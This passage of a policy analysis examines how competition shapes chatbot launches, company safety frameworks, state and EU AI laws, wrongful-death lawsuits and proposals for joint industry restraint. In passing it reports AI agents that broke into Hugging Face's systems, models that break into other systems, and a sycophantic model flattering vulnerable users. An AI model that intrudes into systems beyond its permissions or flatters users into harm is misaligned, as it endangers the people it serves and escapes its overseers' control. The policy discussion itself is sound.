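A company may time a launch to upstage a rival without compromising safety. It might have finished testing a month earlier and waited for the best moment to announce, or brought forward the publicity while holding back the riskiest features. The timing of a launch can at best hint at the company's motive. To show that competition caused an omission, one needs to know which test or safeguard the company had planned, that the company dropped or shortened it, and that it would have kept it without the rival.

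Staff can sometimes report what the company planned and what managers said when they changed the plan. Their accounts are the main reason that GPT-4o's launch is stronger evidence of competition's effect than Bing's, which came a day after Google announced Bard. But the employees who talk to reporters tend to be those who were overruled, and they may not know everything the managers considered. Their testimony is more convincing when the company confirms part of it, as OpenAI's representative did about the "squeezed" week of tests.

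Reporters also have more reason to investigate a launch that went wrong than one that a company quietly delayed, so the known cases probably make companies look more reckless than they usually are. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became news only because people were already expecting the model. A fairer test would compare the same company's launches with and without a close rival. The closest example is Google, which held back its chatbot technology until ChatGPT appeared and then planned to speed up its safety reviews. But ChatGPT also showed Google that the public wanted such a product and would tolerate its mistakes, which might have persuaded even a company with no rivals to launch.

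## Company policies, law and liability

The leading developers have published rules for when they will release a model, and some have stated how a rival's behaviour could change those rules. Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

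### How a framework controls a release

In a safety framework, a developer names dangerous abilities, explains how it will test for them, and lists the mitigations that a model with each ability must have. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

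OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that seldom refuses requests. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also list the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that the safeguard works. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its protections. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation, although a committee of the board oversees their decision. The framework makes it harder to release a dangerous model quickly, but it leaves the decision to the people under the most direct commercial pressure.

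Most of the harms that chatbots have caused so far fall outside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could encourage delusions in many vulnerable users without coming near either threshold. OpenAI has other rules for such harms, but they don't make release depend on mitigations in the same way.

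The April 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems persuasion raises needed solutions across society. It now handles them through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. A "high" persuasion rating could have barred GPT-4o's launch under the earlier version, but would no longer trigger the framework.

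### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

The framework also covers what happens if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could greatly increase the danger to the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its requirements for that type of risk, on three conditions:

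- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The duty to acknowledge the change is useful because outsiders rarely learn which safeguards a company has dropped. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival still allows a large reduction in safeguards. If protection were scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI were at 80 when a rival released a comparable model at 20, OpenAI could drop to 25 and still meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk might prevent so large a drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

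Rivals can also influence a release when OpenAI does not invoke this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and public evidence of how those companies protect them. Under the framework, the three conditions do not apply to this step. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without a formal change in the requirements.

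In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended certain mitigations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only some developers adopted them. It said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this condition requires neither a particular event nor a public statement, so an outsider would find it harder to tell whether the company had used it.

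### Anthropic's change in February 2026

Anthropic's policy had been the firmest of the three. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff had to show either that a model was well below each danger threshold or that it had the safeguards required above that threshold. If they could show neither, Anthropic would "restrict model deployment and further scaling". Many readers understood this as a promise to pause.

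According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version broadened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent mitigations. Anthropic would also have had to press the US government to act.

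Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026, and had revised it four more times by July.

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall short | Restrict deployment and further training | No general promise to pause |
| Filters against known biological and chemical weapons | Required | Kept whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
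| A rival has weaker safeguards | Exception to the company's own requirements | Stronger measures depend largely on what rivals do |
| Public reporting | Reports tied to the policy's thresholds | Report on overall risk every three to six months, plus a list of non-binding goals |

Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, regardless of what its competitors do. This commitment is important for a consumer chatbot because Amodei had warned that companies could save money by dropping such filters.

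An appendix to the policy describes how competitors affect Anthropic's decisions about "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace its entire research staff at a comparable cost. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can already make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Separately, if a competitor's mitigation is much better than Anthropic's and no more expensive to adopt, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

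The appendix doesn't commit Anthropic to delay when it has a close rival with weak safeguards, which is when competition is most likely to be dangerous. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, and it did pause new releases in November. But customers and rivals can't count on a pause in advance.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case to governments and other companies. Governments had acted slowly, and one company alone might be unable to provide some of the protections planned for later models. A company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach one of the levels of security against theft that the research organisation RAND had described.

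Anthropic also credited the old policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's publication. In this case, a "race to the top" seems to have led companies to publish policies, but it did not produce the shared, expensive protections that Anthropic had hoped for.

### Whether one company's restraint reduces the danger

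The main defence of these clauses is that total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

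How much one company's safeguards reduce misuse depends on whether attackers can get the same help from another company's chatbot. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting dangerous help from company A's chatbot and a 60% chance from company B's. If those chances are independent, an attacker who tries both succeeds 62% of the time. If A weakens its safeguards to B's level, that rises to 84%, so A's safeguards still help. But if every attack that works on A's chatbot also works on B's, the attacker succeeds 60% of the time whatever A does.

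Citing a careless competitor hardly justifies weaker protection when the person at risk is the chatbot's own user. A teenager who talks to ChatGPT about suicide is safer if ChatGPT responds well, even if other chatbots respond badly. Some users might leave for a more permissive rival, but most of those who stayed would still benefit. A company has a much stronger argument when it cites a competitor's unfiltered help with weapons.

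Together, the clauses could also allow more risk than any one company intends. Suppose five companies each find that loosening a filter would raise the chance of a disaster by two percentage points, and each considers this too small to be meaningful. Each could cite the others as its reason for loosening, and if all five did loosen their filters, the chance would rise by about ten points.

Williams and Freund at first viewed Anthropic's change rather negatively but became more positive after studying it. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it won't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive protections or a pause. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more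 about their risks.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise it and had said it might drop key commitments if others did not match them. He acknowledged that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself more tightly. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers believe that Anthropic broke its word, and some now expect little from any developer's voluntary commitments.

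Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute instead criticizes Anthropic's policies for focusing too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its chatbot can do now. The frameworks' definitions of severe harm support this criticism, which also applies to OpenAI. The frameworks give filters against weapons the most protection from competitive pressure, and they give no comparable protection to hotline referrals or limits on flattery.

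### What the law requires at release

Laws can hold competing companies to the same requirements, so a company that complies has less reason to fear falling behind. Four sets of rules matter most for chatbots sold in the United States and Europe.

| Law | In force | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | January 1, 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | January 1, 2026 | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
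| New York's RAISE Act | Due January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

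Under SB 53, a covered company can no longer wait until months after launch to publish its evidence on a new frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The law does not set a minimum number of days for testing or require a particular classifier. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

SB 243 deals with everyday harms more directly. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which might include a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Operators must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal users. If they know that a user is a minor, they must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images, and they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

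Because the law depends on whether a company knows that a user is a minor, a company could benefit from not estimating its users' ages, since it would then know of fewer minors. The break reminder requirement may also leave a gap, because a court might have to decide whether a long session split across several chats is one continuing interaction.

The EU AI Act goes further than SB 53 by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance which risks they will accept, put mitigations in place and send the European Commission a report on a model by the time they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to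 sign, although the Act still applies to it.

The American fines are small compared with what a launch can earn. If 1% of ChatGPT's paying users left, OpenAI would lose the equivalent of a $1 million fine in about a day and a half. The EU, by contrast, could fine OpenAI up to $1.2 billion, based on revenue of about $10 billion a quarter. That could easily outweigh the gain from skipping a test, if the company thought the Commission was likely to find out.

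These laws still miss many consumer harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so hundreds of separate deaths would not count. SB 243 covers suicide but includes little on mania, bad medical advice or an adult's growing dependence on a chatbot. None of the three American laws would have required a test for sycophancy before OpenAI's April 2025 update. The EU Act also bans some manipulative systems that cause significant harm, but it would be difficult to prove that ordinary flattery meets that standard.

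### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI (2026) responded to these laws on May 28 by publishing the *Frontier Governance Framework* instead of rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU code. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's own practices, including those that go beyond the law.

The legal document has a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, whereas the framework refers to thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds mitigations that reduce the risk enough.

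Regulation made OpenAI address manipulation again, a year after it had removed persuasion from its own framework. The new framework lists "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Its examples are influence operations and election interference, so a chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking by flattering them would probably not qualify.

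Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that breaks the framework it publishes to comply with the law. A company with two frameworks therefore has a reason to promise little in that one and put its more ambitious promises in the other. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, which thezvi cites as evidence that a company can prepare one framework for the law and another that it actually intends to follow. OpenAI gives a more innocent explanation, that the laws use their own definitions and the Preparedness Framework may need to change faster, and the two explanations can both be true.

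### Lawsuits as a cost of leaving safeguards out

Families have sued over harms that the frameworks mostly do not cover. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI for wrongful death in a California court in August 2025. Their main claims are that ChatGPT's design was defective and OpenAI failed to warn users about the dangers (product liability), and that the company did not take reasonable care (negligence). They later added an allegation that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules for conversations about self-harm in the year before their son died.

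Seven more suits followed in California that November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If they could prove that OpenAI shortened its planned tests to beat Google, a court could treat that haste as evidence of a lack of care.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the Raine complaint, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using the product, and that he had broken its terms of use, which require parental consent for minors and forbid bypassing safeguards. Causation may be the hardest issue for the families, because a jury would have to decide whether the outcome would have been different with another chatbot or none.

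Eight state suits followed Florida's in October 2026. States often sue technology companies under consumer protection law, which lets them seek penalties for misleading statements about safety without proving what caused a particular death. System cards and public promises would then be important evidence. The allegations against OpenAI remain unproven.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the first mother's claims against Character.AI to proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with several families. The settlements gave other companies a reason to expect costs from similar claims, but left no final ruling on what a safe chatbot must do.

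Courts have an old rule for weighing a precaution against its cost. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that someone is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better crisis classifier costs $3 million a year and would prevent one death that has a 50% chance of happening each year. If a court valued the loss at $10 million, the expected loss would be $5 million, and leaving out the classifier would be negligent. Juries seldom do this sum explicitly, but it captures the question they have to answer.

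Competition complicates the calculation because a company could count customers lost to a rival as part of *B*. For society, that loss would mostly be a transfer, since the rival would gain the customers. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, Hand also addressed the defense that nobody else takes a precaution. Tugboat owners had lost barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs had them at the time, but Hand's court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible device. A court could also reject a chatbot company's defense that its rivals have weak safeguards, although the framework clauses would allow the company to take those rivals into account.

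Liability works best for harms that one person can trace to one product, and much less well for a catastrophe that costs hundreds of billions of dollars, because no chatbot company could pay for the damage. Lawsuits and safety frameworks therefore partly cover each other's gaps. But lawsuits are slow. When the Raine family sued, more than a year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI had already replaced the model as ChatGPT's default.

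### Proposals for joint restraint

Company chiefs have also proposed slowing down together. In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had shown what a badly aligned group could do. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers now have capable models to study.

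Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, as some banking supervisors do. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. This order is sensible because a company has little reason to keep a promise to slow down if it can't check whether its rivals are keeping theirs.

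According to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026), Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." Altman also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman's quick response is evidence that one company's public commitment can prompt another. But Thezvi later wrote that the evaluators were not getting the full access the companies had promised, partly because developers want to protect their trade secrets.

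On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check their controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. They will also meet regularly to develop common standards.

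Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator and a test that suit it. The accord does little for teenagers in distress, because the risks it lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.

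In November, Amodei proposed turning voluntary steps into American law. He named five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also wrote that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with them should not protect a company from lawsuits. The last two points matter for consumers because state laws and lawsuits currently deal with more everyday harms than the federal proposals do.

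OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, the same week as a bipartisan draft bill (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The two companies may support federal rules because each would accept a burden more willingly if its rivals had to bear it too. They may also want to influence rules that they expect anyway.

### China, competition law and incumbents' advantage

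A slowdown in the United States would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei argues that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that controls on advanced chips can help preserve that lead. He does not want a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He suggests that an agreement with China start with a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a limit on how fast AI improves itself would be harder still.

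The argument about competition with China is stronger for the most advanced models than for ordinary chatbots. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, as DeepSeek did with R1, no later agreement can withdraw the copies. But few of the protections for ordinary users depend on what China does. An American company would lose no strategic advantage by testing for sycophancy or sending faster alerts to parents.

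Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Agreements between rivals to delay products or limit what they sell are a typical target of antitrust law, since they may benefit the companies at customers' expense. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that competitors can discuss safety. Constantin reports that the EU could not grant a similar waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only comparable guidance on standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

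Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to test for longer can look like an agreement to spend less on safety. An agreement between rivals would lengthen testing in the launch game but reduce safety training in Tsoy's model. An exemption would therefore be safer if it allowed companies to share attack methods and set minimum tests, with a government representative present, but not to agree on prices or a cap on safety spending.

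Strict rules may also favour the companies that already lead. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece published before the September essay, argues that heavier regulation would entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors. For example, if embedded evaluators and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $40 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million.

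Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting small developers from the most expensive duties, as California did with its $500 million revenue threshold. However, the exemption also covers a small company that builds a very capable model, which will become more likely as training gets cheaper. Nor does it change the incentives of a large company that is behind its rivals, such as xAI in 2025, which could afford the safeguards but may see weaker ones as a way to catch up.
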